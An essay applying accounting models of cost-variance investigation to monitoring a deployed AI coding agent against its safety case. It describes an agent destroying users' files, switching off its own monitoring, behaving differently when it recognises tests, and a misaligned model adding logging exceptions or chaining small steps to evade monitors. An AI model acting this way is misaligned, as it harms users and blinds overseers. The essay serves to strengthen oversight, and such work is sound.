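Dyckman's model of 1969 returns to two states, in control and out of control, but adds a prior probability, meaning the probability of a change before the latest result comes in. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the new evidence:

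odds after the count = odds before the count × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the count is if the rate has doubled than if it hasn't. For a weekly count of x from the coding agent, it is 2^x × e^(−4), the same factor as in Wald's test.

Suppose the company starts the week believing there is a 5% chance that the rate has doubled. The prior odds are 0.05 / 0.95, or 0.053. A count of 9 has a likelihood ratio of 9.4, which raises the odds to 0.49, or a probability of 33%. The chance that nothing has changed is still 67%, even though a count that high is rare in an ordinary week.

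| Destructive actions in the week | Probability that the rate has doubled |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 3.0% |
| 6 | 5.8% |
| 7 | 11% |
| 8 | 19.8% |
| 9 | 33% |
| 10 | 49.7% |
| 11 | 66% |

The company can now turn any pair of costs into a weekly trigger.

| Cost of a missed change, in investigations | Critical probability | Investigate at | Share of ordinary weeks investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
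| 2 | 50% | 11 or more | 0.3% |
| 5 | 20% | 9 or more | 2.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 7 or more | 11% |
| 50 | 2% | 5 or more | 37% |
| 100 | 1% | 4 or more | 57% |

If a missed change costs 5 times as much as an investigation, the trigger is 9. At 50 times, it falls to 5, barely above the expected 4, and the company will investigate more than a third of the weeks in which nothing has changed. The three-standard-deviation limit of 11 is the right trigger only if a missed change costs between about 1.5 and 2 times as much as an investigation. A company that adopts this conventional limit implicitly accepts that ratio, which seems far too low for an agent that destroys people's data.

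The prior matters about as much as the costs. With the ratio still at 5, a prior of 1% would raise the trigger from 9 to 11, and a prior of 20% would lower it to 6. A high prior would make sense just after a release, and a lower one once the agent has been stable for a while. More than half of the behaviours that OpenAI forecast for GPT-5.4 had shifted noticeably, up or down, so a prior of 5% would be too low for the first weeks of a new model.

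Dyckman also carries the probability forward from one period to the next. He uses g for the probability that a process in control stays that way for another period. Once it goes out of control, it stays out until someone repairs it. For the coding agent, a 5% chance of changing in any given week means that g is 0.95. If d is the probability at the end of last week that the rate had already doubled, this week's prior is

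d + (1 − d) × (1 − g).

In the ten invented weeks from the cusum example, no count was higher than 8, so a company that reset the probability to 5% each week would never have reached the 20% needed to investigate. With Dyckman's updating, the probability reached 25% in week 5, the first week with 8 destructive actions. It fell back to 24% after a quiet week 7, then climbed to 64% in week 8 and 96% in week 10. The cusum raised its alarm only in week 10. Dyckman's rule was faster partly because it assumes a change every 20 weeks on average, and it would raise more false alarms if changes were rarer.

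### How much a missed change costs

So far L has been a number that someone supplies. Suppose an investigation of the coding agent takes $10,000 of staff time, and a doubled rate causes an extra $5,000 of damage a week. If the change would last 10 weeks, L is $50,000, the cost of five investigations. If it would last 100 weeks, L is $500,000, the cost of fifty. The choice between a trigger of 9 and a trigger of 5 can therefore depend on a guess about how long a fault would last.

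Dyckman's formula, as Gribbin gives it, ties the guess to a planning period. A repaired process may break again, so a repair made now still holds after j months with probability g^j. If a change adds an extra cost h each month and n months remain, then

L = h × (g + g² + … + g^n).

In one of Gribbin's examples, an investigation costs $30, a change adds $20 a month, g is 0.9 and 11 months remain. The repair will save about 6.2 months of extra cost, so L is $124 and the critical probability is 24%. With one month left, L is only $18, so an investigation would cost more than it could save. The same logic would apply to an AI model that its developer is about to replace, if the fault doesn't carry over to the next model, but the developer often can't be sure of that until it has investigated.

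Even this formula leaves out the fact that a company that does nothing this week will get another count next week and can investigate then. Koehler makes this point against Bierman's figure of four years. If the company checked its accounts every year, the chance of the problem going unnoticed into the fourth year would be only about 3%. Largay observes that a manager can't estimate L properly without knowing in advance when future investigations will happen.

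Kaplan (1969) solved this by calculating the future decisions as well. Let V(q) be the lowest expected cost from now on if the probability of a change is q. Let R(q) be the expected cost of running the process for one more period from that starting point and then making the best decision every time after that. An investigation repairs any fault, so it resets the probability of a change to 1 − g, the chance that a sound process slips in the next period. Therefore

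V(q) = the smaller of C + R(1 − g) and R(q).

The first figure is the cost of investigating now, and the second is the cost of waiting. The critical probability is the value of q at which the two costs are equal. The accountant finds it by dynamic programming, starting with the last period, where there is no future to consider, and working backwards. Kaplan also discounts later costs, since a dollar next year is worth less than a dollar today.

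The calculation is laborious, but the result is simple to use. *Bayesian Process Control for Attributes* studies the same kind of problem for the share of defective items in a sample. It shows that the decision requires only the updated probability of a shift, and that the lowest-cost policy is a control limit on that probability.

### A single number to compare with the count

In 1978 and 1979, Dittman and Prakash dropped the updating. They looked for the fixed cut-off with the lowest long-run average cost, so that a manager only has to compare each month's figure with it. Gribbin reports that they found very little loss from using this simpler rule instead of Kaplan's.

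The same idea works for the coding agent. Suppose again that the rate has a 5% chance of doubling each week, and that an investigation always restores it. On average there are then 19 ordinary weeks before each change. Let α be the share of ordinary weeks that reach the trigger, and w the average number of weeks a doubled rate takes to reach it. Each cycle includes 19α false alarms, one justified investigation and w weeks of extra damage at h dollars a week, so

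average weekly cost = [C × (1 + 19α) + h × w] / (19 + w).

With C at $10,000 and h at $5,000, the results are:

| Investigate at | Average wait after a doubling | Average cost per week |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 1.1 weeks | $4,280 |
| 7 or more | 1.5 weeks | $1,870 |
| 9 or more | 2.5 weeks | $1,230 |
| 11 or more | 5.4 weeks | $1,540 |
| 12 or more | 8.9 weeks | $1,960 |

The best trigger is 9. A company that assumed a missed change would last 100 weeks would choose 5 and spend more than three times as much, nearly all of it on false alarms. The three-standard-deviation limit costs about a quarter more than the best trigger. If the extra damage were 20 times larger, at $100,000 a week, the best trigger would fall only to 6, because weekly checking already limits how long a change can last.

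### Whether the elaborate models did better

In 1976, Magee used a simulation to compare seven rules for deciding when to investigate a variance. The simplest was to investigate every unfavourable variance. Three others used thresholds of 10%, one standard deviation and two standard deviations, and the two most complex were Dyckman's and Kaplan's models. The seventh assumed perfect knowledge of the process and served as a benchmark. Magee scored the rules by their total cost over a year, including investigations and the running costs of the process. Kaplan's model had the lowest cost of the six realistic rules, but the two-standard-deviation rule cost only slightly more.

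In one of the two cases Gribbin tabulates, the process had a 90% chance of staying in control each month, an investigation cost $60 and a change added $50 a month. Investigating every unfavourable variance cost $446 a year, and the 10% rule cost $323. The two-standard-deviation rule cost $151, slightly less than Dyckman's model at $161. Perfect knowledge would have brought the cost down only a little further, to $127. When the chance of staying in control was 70%, Dyckman's model cost less than the two-standard-deviation rule, at $415 against $434.

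In a 1978 field experiment, Jacobs compared six models on both kinds of error and what those errors cost. No model was consistently the best. Models that used earlier observations did somewhat better as a group than those that used only the latest one. Dyckman's and Kaplan's models gave similar results. As Gribbin notes, Jacobs measured physical quantities, such as the amount of material used, so the findings may not apply to costs in dollars.

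These results are encouraging for an AI company that lacks the data for Kaplan's model. Most of the benefit came from replacing a round percentage with a limit based on chance variation, and then from keeping track of earlier results. But in Magee's simulation, an investigation and a missed change had similar costs. The two-standard-deviation rule does not account for costs, so there is no reason to expect it to work well when a missed change costs fifty times as much as an investigation.

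All of these models need a description of how results vary. Gribbin collected weekly labour variances from 14 departments of a manufacturing plant and tested whether they were normally distributed. For the dollar amounts, one test rejected normality in five departments and another in six. For the percentages, both tests rejected it in all but two departments.

Wrongly assuming a normal distribution can change whether someone investigates. In Gribbin's worked example, costs are $3.21 over budget in one month and $14.00 over in the next. The critical probability, above which an investigation is worthwhile, is 26% in the second month. Someone who assumes a normal distribution calculates a 28% probability of a change and investigates, while someone who uses the correct, lopsided distribution calculates 20% and doesn't. Over a simulated year, though, the mistake raised costs very little, from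 $378 to $383 for Dyckman's model and from $397 to $400 for Dittman and Prakash's.

Getting the amount of variation wrong was much more expensive. When the true standard deviation was 10 and the manager assumed 30, the yearly cost in one case nearly doubled, from $121 to $238. An AI company is likely to make the opposite mistake and assume too little variation, because it treats clustered events as independent. Suppose the week's 9 destructive actions came from three faulty scripts that each ran three times, and that such actions always occur in groups of three. The company then has three independent incidents, compared with an expected average of 1.3. The probability that the rate has doubled is 10%, rather than the 33% it would be if all 9 actions were independent.

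### A problem few managers had

Martin's bibliography of variance analysis lists well over a hundred works, including a 1984 review by Boer titled "Solutions in search of a problem". In that title, Boer accuses researchers of building models for a problem that few managers had. Gribbin reports that Boer also doubted that cost variances follow the normal distribution, partly because workers, supervisors' moods, pressure from above and the quality of materials all vary, so a plant rarely stays stable from one period to the next. Gribbin adds that Boer and Magee both objected that managers may not know the quantities the models require. According to Largay, research fell off sharply after 1969 because Kaplan's and Dyckman's approach was too hard to compute for problems of a practical size.

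Computing power no longer limits the use of these models, but a lack of data still does, and AI systems are hardly more stable than factories. Magee (1977), in *Cost Control with Imperfect Parameter Knowledge*, accepts that users seldom know the quantities they need, and mentions in particular the average cost when a process is out of control. The coding agent's company has the same problem: it can forecast 2 destructive actions per 100,000 sessions from its tests, but it has no comparable evidence that a change would raise the rate to 4 rather than to 3 or 40.

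On the other hand, an AI developer needs a decision model more than a factory manager did. A foreman can walk over to a machine, and often knows it is malfunctioning before the ledger shows it, but nobody watches 200,000 AI sessions a week. A developer with dozens of indicators and a small team needs a way to decide which deviations to investigate, even if the inputs are rough.

A company that can't estimate the cost of a missed change can also use a rough model in reverse, to work out the cost its current trigger implies. If the release team investigates at 11 and believes the chance of a change is as high as 5%, its trigger implies that a missed change costs less than two investigations, and its managers can ask whether that is true.

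### When a missed change could be catastrophic

The critical probability is C / L, so it approaches zero as L grows. With a 5% prior, even a week without destructive actions leaves about a 0.1% chance that the rate has doubled. If L is more than about 1,040 times C, the rule is to investigate whatever the count, even if it is zero. When the loss is on the scale of many deaths, following this rule seems to mean investigating everything, which doesn't help a team that has to choose what to investigate.

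One reply is to make the first look cheap. Most of the models allow only a full investigation or none. *An evaluation of alternative cost variance investigation models* adds a partial investigation as a third option, on the grounds that managers are often short of time and money. If a quick look costs c and finds an existing fault with probability s, it is worth doing when

q × s × L > c.

Suppose a quick look at the coding agent means reading the transcripts of the week's destructive actions. This takes a twentieth of the effort of a full investigation and would reveal a real change 60% of the time. If L is five investigations, the critical probability for the quick look is 0.05 / (0.6 × 5), or 1.7%, so the company should read the transcripts whenever the count is 5 or more.

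If the reader finds nothing, a real change becomes less likely:

new q = q × (1 − s) / (1 − q × s).

After a week with 9 destructive actions, a reading that finds nothing lowers the probability of a change from 33% to 16%, which is below the 20% needed for a full investigation, so the company can stop. After a week with 10, the probability falls from 50% to 28%, and the company should go on to the full investigation. This two-stage rule lets the company respond to small deviations at little cost and reserve the full investigation for cases that still warrant it after the first reading.

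How much this saves depends on how good the quick look is. In one of Largay's examples, adding an exploratory investigation reduced the highest expected cost by only 3%, which may not justify keeping the option. Largay adds that managers will use the option more often if it is cheap and likely to find the fault. Kaplan had suggested a more general version in which the manager chooses how much to spend, and spending more raises the chance of finding the cause. Koehler compares the choice to looking for a lost golf ball. A player might not look for a worn ball at all, but might spend ten minutes looking for a one-dollar ball and twenty for a two-dollar one.

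Dotan and Henig show in *The value of multiple testing in cost variance investigation* (1993) that the best investigation generally consists of more than one test and sometimes uses every test available. In the coding-agent example, each look that finds nothing multiplies the odds of a hidden change by 0.4. Eight such looks would bring a probability of 0.1% below one in a million, and together they would cost less than half as much as a full investigation.

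That calculation requires the looks to be independent, but eight people's readings of the same transcripts would not be. If the agent's record of its actions leaves out the important one, they will all miss it. The company would need different kinds of evidence, such as customers' backups, server logs and new tests of the agent. Cheap, repeated checks lower the cost of constant investigation, but they don't change the rule's result when the loss is unlimited.

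A better reply concerns what L measures. It is the loss that an investigation would avert, which can be far smaller than the harm people fear. For a catastrophe,

L = D × r × a,

where D is the damage, r is the extra probability of the catastrophe if the change goes uncorrected until the next check, and a is the probability that the investigation finds the cause in time to prevent it. Suppose D is $10 billion, and a doubled rate of file deletion would add one chance in a million of such a disaster by next week. If an investigation had an even chance of preventing it, L would be $5,000. That is less than the $10,000 cost, so the remote catastrophe alone would not justify an investigation even if the company were sure that the rate had doubled.

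Suppose that the indicator is the number of times the agent switches off its own monitoring, and that an uncorrected rise would add one chance in a thousand of disaster. L is then $5 million, and the critical probability is 0.2%. Under the formula, weaker evidence is therefore enough to justify an investigation when an indicator has a plausible path to disaster. But nobody can yet calculate r for an indicator such as lying about tools, so a developer that wants fewer investigations could choose a small value. The people who set r should therefore write down their reasoning before release, along with the forecast.

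The value of a also needs care. If the harm would happen within minutes, an investigation that takes a week can't prevent it, so L is close to zero however severe the harm is. The company should still act. It should restrict the agent first, since that can work in time, and investigate afterwards.

Limited staff also weaken the case for investigating every indicator that bears on catastrophic harm. Koehler treats C as an opportunity cost, because investigators who work on one problem can't work on another. If several indicators bear on catastrophic harm, the cost of investigating one includes the chance of missing a disaster behind the others. Both sides of the comparison are then large, and the critical probability is no longer close to zero. Largay describes choosing the set of investigations with the lowest total expected cost within a fixed budget. A safety team could do something similar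 each week by ranking its open deviations by q × L per hour of work. The ranking needs only relative values of L, which are easier to agree on than the absolute loss from a catastrophe. It doesn't show whether the budget is large enough, but a team whose list always contains serious deviations that it never reaches has good grounds to ask for more people.

### More than two states

Dyckman's and Kaplan's models assume that a process is either in control or out of control, with one known average for each. An AI agent's rate could rise a little, rise a lot or creep up over months. Largay extends the models to any number of states and weighs each by its probability. With one loss for each state, the simple rule becomes

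q₁L₁ + q₂L₂ + … > C.

Suppose there is a 5% prior chance that the coding agent's rate has risen to 6 destructive actions a week and a 3% chance that it has risen to 12. After a week with 9, those probabilities become 19% and 14%. The probability of a change is 33%, the same as in the two-state example, but more than half of it now comes from the possible rise to 6, which is below the safety case's limit of 8 a week.

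If the loss is proportional to the number of extra destructive actions, and a doubled rate is still as bad as five investigations, then the smaller rise is equivalent to 2.5 investigations and the larger one to 10. The expected loss is 0.19 × 2.5 + 0.14 × 10, or about 1.9 investigations, so the company should investigate. About three quarters of that expected loss comes from the larger rise, although it is the less likely of the two. A two-state model would have hidden this, and it could not have accounted for a change that nobody had listed.

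### When an investigation can't promise a repair

In these models, an investigation always returns the process to normal immediately. That may be reasonable for a machine that has gone out of adjustment, but a developer that finds out why its agent deletes files may still not know how to prevent the deletions, or may prevent them in a way that causes another failure.

If a repair works only half the time, L falls by half. The critical probability in the main example then rises from 20% to 40%, and the trigger moves from 9 to 10. Taken literally, this means a company has less reason to investigate problems with its agent when it is less able to fix them.

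This conclusion is wrong for a safety case, because repair is only one possible response to what an investigation finds. A company that confirms a doubled rate but can't correct it can still restrict the agent, warn its users or reopen the premise. L should include the harm those steps would prevent. If the company would withdraw the agent whenever it found an unfixable fault, the investigation could avert nearly as much harm as a successful repair, though the company would lose the product for a while.

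An investigation can be worthwhile even if it finds nothing. Magee describes a "learning model" in which the manager investigates partly to find out how the process behaves. In the first weeks after a release, the company knows little about what a changed agent would look like. A few investigations that the simple formula would not justify could give it better values of q and L for later decisions. The models of the 1960s assign no value to that knowledge, so their triggers are probably too high for a new system.

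## Finding whether the model, the traffic, the measurement or the argument is at fault

Once the company knows that the coding agent's count has really risen, it still has to find out why, because different causes need different responses. Accountants faced the same problem when firms began to plan with formal decision models, such as calculations of how much of each product to make. Costs could then differ from the plan because the factory had performed poorly or because the calculation used a wrong figure. Dopuch, Birnberg and Demski (1967), in *An extension of standard cost variance analysis*, distinguished controlling the process from controlling the model. In their account, the two differ in how management should respond, which depends on where the deviation probably came from. They sort deviations into types 1, 2-a and 2-b, and complain that standard cost systems concentrated on the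 first two and could not show when a type 2-b deviation was critical to the decision itself.

The 1967 paper is about costs, but a safety case resembles a decision model in that the company used it to decide whether to release the agent. If the comparison holds, the company can fix a process fault by repairing the agent and keep the old argument, but a model fault requires a new argument, because repairing the agent won't make a false premise true.

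Accountants often make a similar separation by splitting a variance into a planning part (the standard was wrong) and an operating part (performance was off). In an example from CPA Ireland's *Standard Costing*, a labour bill comes in €955 under budget. The workers took 16,632 hours, which was less than the 16,940 budgeted but more than the 16,170 allowed by the revised standard. After a similar correction for wages, the planning variance is €2,502.50 favourable and the operating variance is €1,547.50 unfavourable.

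The weak point of this split is that someone has to write the revised standard after seeing the results. According to *Capacity Costing and Inventory Variance Analysis* (2021), a similar split that Hulbert and Toy proposed for marketing in 1977 relied on information that managers have only at the end of the budget period. A release team under pressure could always decide that the forecast was too strict and the agent is fine, so it needs checks that could prove that decision wrong.

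### A check for each source

A deviation in the coding agent's count could have four sources, and each has a check that helps to isolate it.

| Source of the deviation | Check | Consequence for the safety case |
|---|---|---|
| The agent behaves differently | Replay old traffic through the current agent | Repair or restrict the agent; the argument can stand if the repair works |
| Users bring different tasks | Reweight the old rates by the new mix of tasks | Limit the agent to the old uses, or argue for the new ones |
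| The grader or monitor errs | Relabel a sample by hand | Correct the counts, including those behind the forecast |
| A premise was false | Test the premise directly | Write a new argument, or change the circumstances so that the premise becomes true |

The company replays old traffic by giving the current agent the tasks from before release, with the same tools and grader. The original tests produced 20 destructive actions in 1 million sessions. A replay should produce about 20 again if the agent hasn't changed, and about 40 if its rate has doubled. OpenAI used a similar comparison to trace its calculator-hacking miss.

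Running the old version of the agent on only the 9 sessions that went wrong would take much less computing than running it on all million, but the old version would tend to look better even if it is just as likely to fail. Those sessions are in the sample because the new version failed in them, partly through bad luck. A fair comparison requires running both versions many times on those sessions.

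Hand labelling the 9 flagged sessions shows how many flags are wrong, but not what the monitors missed. The company also has to relabel the test results. If a third of the deployment flags turn out to be wrong, perhaps a third were also wrong in testing, in which case the forecast was too high by the same proportion and the rise is still there.

Missed events are harder to find because they are rare. If the monitors miss 4 destructive actions among 200,000 sessions, someone who reads 1,000 unflagged sessions at random has about a 2% chance of finding at least one. The company can improve the odds by narrowing the search. If only 4,000 sessions contain a deletion command, and all the missed actions are among them, reading 1,000 of those at random gives about a 68% chance.

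The company can also plant known destructive actions in recorded sessions and see how many the monitors flag. If they flag 50 out of 100, they probably detect between 40% and 60% of actions like those (a 95% confidence interval). Actions that nobody thought to plant may be harder to detect.

Labellers shouldn't see the grader's verdict before giving their own. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* lists automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's judgment, among the ways human oversight fails.

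The company can test a premise directly instead of waiting for an error in it to affect the weekly count. The coding agent's safety case assumes that users can't recover from 10% of destructive actions. To check this, the company could try 100 restores from customers' backups. If 30 fail, the true share is probably between 21% and 40%. At the forecast rate of 2 destructive actions per 100,000 sessions, any share above 20% breaks the limit of 0.4 permanent losses, so the safety case's conclusion would fail even though the agent behaved as the company predicted.

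If the agent recognises the test environment and takes more care there, replaying the old tests will again produce about 20 destructive actions and seem to clear the agent. In that case, the premise that the tests represent real use is false. To check that premise, the company would have to give the agent the same tasks in a convincing copy of a customer's system and compare the rates of destructive actions.

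### Splitting a rise into task mix and behaviour

Accountants split a cost overrun into the part due to price and the part due to quantity. The same arithmetic can separate a change in users' tasks from a change in how often the agent misbehaves on each kind of task. The invented figures below cover ten weeks and 2 million sessions, in which the agent took 80 destructive actions instead of the expected 40. Rates are per 100,000 sessions.

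| Kind of session | Share in tests | Rate in tests | Share after release | Rate after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing code | 90% | 1 | 80% | 1 |
| Managing servers and databases | 10% | 11 | 20% | 16 |
| All sessions | 100% | 2 | 100% | 4 |

The overall rate has risen by 2. To find how much of that comes from the mix, the company applies the old rates to the new shares:

mix part = (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 11) − 2 = 1.0

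The rest comes from the rates, weighted by the new shares:

rate part = 0.8 × (1 − 1) + 0.2 × (16 − 11) = 1.0

So half of the rise comes from users bringing riskier work. The split depends slightly on a convention, because 0.5 of the rate part (0.1 × 5) exists only because both server sessions and their rate increased, and could be counted in either part. CPA Ireland follows the same convention in its planning variances, valuing the change in hours at the old wage and applying the change in wages to the new hours.

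The overlap matters to the safety case because the two changes together bring the rate to 4.0, the limit, and neither would have done so alone. The rate would be 3.0 if only the task mix had changed and 2.5 if only the agent's behaviour on server tasks had changed. The company could restore some margin by fixing the agent or by restricting server work, regardless of whether the behaviour or the mix changed more.

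The 64 destructive server actions do not establish that the agent has got worse, because the forecast of 44 was itself uncertain. If the forecast had been exact, the chance of seeing 64 or more would have been about 0.3%. But it was based on only 11 events in 100,000 test sessions, which is consistent with any rate from about 5.5 to 19.7 per 100,000. The agent may always have had the observed rate of 16 per 100,000. Replaying many more server tasks through the version that the company originally tested would help to settle this.

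A second limitation is that the split only accounts for differences between the chosen categories. If customers who manage databases have moved from small ones to large, tangled ones, the effect appears in the rate part, where it looks like a fault in the agent. A grader that has become stricter about server tasks would show up there as well. The company can be fairly sure what the mix part means, but less sure about the rate part, because it includes every change the mix part doesn't capture.

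Drury (1981), in *Mix Variances in Management Accounting*, warns that a wrong analysis can lead managers to address the wrong problem and speed up a decline. Similarly, if the company retrained the agent to ask permission before every deletion when the real cause was a shift towards server work, people editing code might learn to approve the requests without reading them.

### Which check to do first

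The models for deciding when to investigate do not cover where to look. *Optimizing the Search for Cost Deviation Sources* starts from the premise that one deviation can have several causes, each needing a different search, and models the best order in which to check them.

In a simple version, only one cause is at work and the right check always finds it. The cheapest order is then by probability divided by cost. Here are some guesses for the coding agent:

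| Check | Probability that it finds the cause | Days of work |
|---|---|---|
| Reweight by task | 35% | 0.5 |
| Relabel by hand | 20% | 1 |
| Replay old traffic | 35% | 5 |
| Test the premise directly | 10% | 3 |

The search takes an average of 3.7 days in that order, but 5.9 days if the team starts with the replay because the agent seems the most likely cause.

The details of a deviation can change the order in which its possible causes should be checked. Livnat, Ronen and Swirski (1981), in *Dissaggregation of deviations in cost analysis*, propose using a reported total to update what managers already believe about its possible sources, which is cheaper than monitoring every source separately. For instance, the rise may have begun in the week someone rewrote the grader's instructions. If a fault in the grader would produce that timing 90% of the time and the other causes only 10%, the probability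 that the grader is at fault goes from 20% to 69%, so relabelling should come first.

A deviation can also have more than one cause, as in the example with the two kinds of session. A team that stops at the first cause it finds will sometimes explain only part of the deviation. It should keep looking until the causes it has found account for most of it.

### When the count falls or doesn't move

So far the monitors have caught every destructive action, which no real monitor does. The count that the company should expect is

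sessions × true rate × share detected.

With 200,000 sessions a week, 2 incidents of file destruction per 100,000 sessions and perfect detection, the expected number of recorded incidents is 4 a week. If the true rate doubles while the detection rate halves, the expected number is still 4, so a control chart of recorded incidents can't reveal the change. Yet the agent is now at the limit of its safety case, and half of the people whose files it destroys don't appear in the company's records.

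One update could cause both changes. Perhaps the new version of the agent deletes files by writing and running a script, while the old one issued the delete command directly. The new version might delete more files by accident that way, and a monitor that looks for the command would miss these deletions.

If detection gets worse and the true rate doesn't rise, the count falls, which can look like an improvement. A company that followed the simplest rule Gribbin describes, which is to investigate only unfavourable variances, would therefore ignore a likely sign of a broken monitor.

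A four-week total shows a fall more reliably than a single week's count, which is too small. The company expects to count 16 destructive actions in four weeks. The chance of counting 7 or fewer is 1% if nothing has changed and 45% if the monitors have started to miss half.

Two real changes can also cancel each other out. In the example with two kinds of session, server work might shrink from 10% to 5% of sessions while the agent's rate on it doubles from 11 to 22. The overall rate would be 2.05, almost exactly as forecast. If server work then returned to 10%, the rate would be 3.1, and at 20% it would be 5.2, well past the limit. Similarly, the workers in CPA Ireland's example were slow, but comparing them with the wrong budget made them look fast.

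So the company needs to run some checks on a schedule, regardless of the count. Planting test actions every week and trying a few restores every month would take fairly little effort. The split by task takes half a day and is worth doing even when the total agrees with the forecast.

### Sessions that nobody monitors

Some customers will refuse monitoring, and the conclusion "safe enough" presumably covers them too. If 50,000 unmonitored sessions a week take place in addition to the 200,000 monitored ones, the overall rate is

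0.8 × monitored rate + 0.2 × unmonitored rate.

With a monitored rate of 2 and a fifth of traffic unmonitored, the overall rate stays within the limit of 4 as long as the unmonitored rate is no more than 12. The company can therefore tolerate a lot of uncertainty about that fifth. If 90% of sessions were unmonitored, the unmonitored rate could be no more than about 4.2, and the monitored count would be very weak evidence about whether the case held.

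Assuming that monitored and unmonitored customers are alike would be risky, because hospitals and banks may be more likely to refuse monitoring, and they have more to lose. OpenAI's forecasts have the same gap because they left out enterprise accounts.

The company can use indirect evidence to estimate the rate of destructive actions among unmonitored customers. Suppose monitored customers ask for help restoring files after about half of all destructive actions. If unmonitored customers make 3 such requests a week, that suggests 6 destructive actions in 50,000 sessions, or 12 per 100,000, which is the most the company can tolerate. This estimate assumes that both groups ask for help equally often. Customers could also run the grader on their own systems and send back only the counts, which would give the company a rate without showing it anyone's data.

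A developer may also lack records because something has interfered with them. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case describe how a misaligned model helping maintain a company's computing infrastructure could add an exception to the logging rules, leaving a gap that a later model could exploit. They rate the plausibility of this as low to moderate but rising, and say it would be hard to detect because "logging gaps are by definition invisible to the logging system". An independent record, such as the cloud provider's bill for computing time, could reveal that some activity is missing from the logs.

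Finding the fault is hardest when a developer has openly released a model's weights, because anyone can then run the model on their own machines, modify it or remove its safeguards. The developer has no traffic to reweight and no sessions to relabel. It can rerun old tests on its own copy, but that won't show what other people's modified copies do.

The developer of an open-weights model can still test the safety case's premises directly. If the safety case claims that the model is too weak to help with some kind of attack, the developer can keep testing that claim with better prompts, better tools and further training, and watch for public reports of misuse. A claim about how often users will see a harmful reply has much less support, because nobody can count the replies. Finding a false premise also does less good, because the developer can't recall the copies, though it can warn people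 and avoid making the same argument for its next release. The developer therefore has to do most of the work of finding faults in the argument before it publishes the weights.

### How reviewers traced doubts to premises in DeepMind's case

Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by scheming contains almost no rates, so its reviewers had to look for faults in the premises. Six people spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They worked from published documents rather than observations of the deployed model, but the method would also suit a developer whose deployed model has behaved unexpectedly.

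The argument has two branches:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness, meaning an understanding of its own circumstances.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

If both claims are true, the conclusion follows. Observing that the model is stealthier than DeepMind thought would weaken the second claim, though the case could still hold if the model lacked situational awareness. Observing severe harm that involved no stealth would weaken the first claim, and more tests of Gemini's stealth could not restore it.

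The reviewers looked for counterexamples to the first claim among human accidents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, someone had access to an important system and the ordinary controls failed, so the damage required no covert skill.

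These examples bear most directly on the supporting premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. CrowdStrike is the stronger example, because Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. DeepMind could reply that its paper is mainly about scheming, not accidents. But the reviewers point out that the top-level claim in its diagram is broader, stating that the model could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned. The accidents count under that wording, so DeepMind would need either a narrower claim or a better argument about oversight, and retraining Gemini would not help.

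The reviewers examined the claim that Gemini lacks the two abilities, stealth and situational awareness, by asking whether the tests measured the right thing, whether the model clearly did badly on them, and whether the results carry over to deployment. They found moderate evidence that the model lacks top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but weak evidence that it lacks such stealth in deployment. They reached a similar verdict on situational awareness. They gave no numerical likelihood ratios because the inputs would have been highly subjective.

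One reason for the gap is that DeepMind tested the language model by itself. The reviewers list eleven components of a realistic deployment, including memory, access to tools, safety monitors and human reviewers, and the tests cover only one of them. A model could gradually learn about its surroundings from notes stored in memory. A series of file reads and small configuration changes could add up to harm without any single step setting off a monitor. A developer that saw this happen and replayed the tasks with the model alone would find nothing wrong, so a replay has to include the whole system.

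Along with re-evaluation triggers, the reviewers call for a process that feeds near misses and odd behaviour back into the risk assessment. They also want validity boundaries defined by model version, deployment context and capability thresholds. Without such a mechanism, they write, even a good case "degrades silently". None of their suggested triggers covers a change in the monitors, which seems worth adding.

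The review gives no numerical limits, but the coding agent's safety case is simple enough that some can be calculated and used as validity conditions. The case holds if server work makes up no more than 30% of sessions and everything else is as forecast. It also holds if the monitors catch at least half of all destructive actions and the count stays at its usual 4 a week, or if no more than 20% of restores fail and the rate stays at its forecast of 2. But each of these limits uses up the whole margin. If server work has already reached 20% of sessions, which raises the expected rate to 3, the case holds only if no more than about 13% of restores fail. The company would therefore have to set all three limits tighter or recalculate them together.

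## When a single event is enough

Those limits all concern events the company expected to happen at some rate. A safety case can also depend on something not happening. Suppose the company argued that its coding agent would not break into outsiders' computers and, when a reviewer pressed for a number, put the rate at no more than 1 in 100 million sessions. At 200,000 sessions a week, that is at most about one break-in every ten years.

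A control chart is not much use here. With an expected count of 0.002 break-ins a week, Shewhart's formula gives an upper limit of 0.14, so even one break-in would be far over the limit, and a week with none is almost no evidence of anything. The company needs a way to decide how much a single event should change its mind.

### What a clean record can prove

Surgeons face this problem when an operation has had no serious complications so far. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend a simple formula to them, which statisticians call the rule of three. If an event hasn't happened in n cases, and n is more than 30, the upper 95% limit on its probability is about 3/n. This limit is the highest probability that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no events. If the probability is p per session, the chance of n sessions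 without the event is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3.

A million sessions without a break-in are therefore still consistent with a rate of 3 per million, which is 300 times what the company claimed. To support its claim from the absence of break-ins alone, the company would need 300 million sessions without one, or about 29 years of traffic.

If one break-in occurs in the million sessions, the upper limit on the rate rises only from 3 to 4.7 per million, but the lower limit rises from zero to about 5 per 100 million (by the same 5% test). The company's claimed rate of 1 per 100 million is now below the range, which makes it hard to defend.

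Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, studied the same limits for computers whose failure could be disastrous. One of their results concerns an observer who starts with no view about the failure rate and then watches a system run for a time t without failing. The chance that it will run for a further time s without failing is

t / (t + s).

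After a million sessions without a failure, the chance that the next million will also be failure-free is only 50%, and the chance for the next 100 million is about 1%. Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, such as the system's structure, how its reliability improved as engineers fixed faults, and good engineering practice. They concluded that combining these sources helps, but not enough to validate such extreme levels of software reliability.

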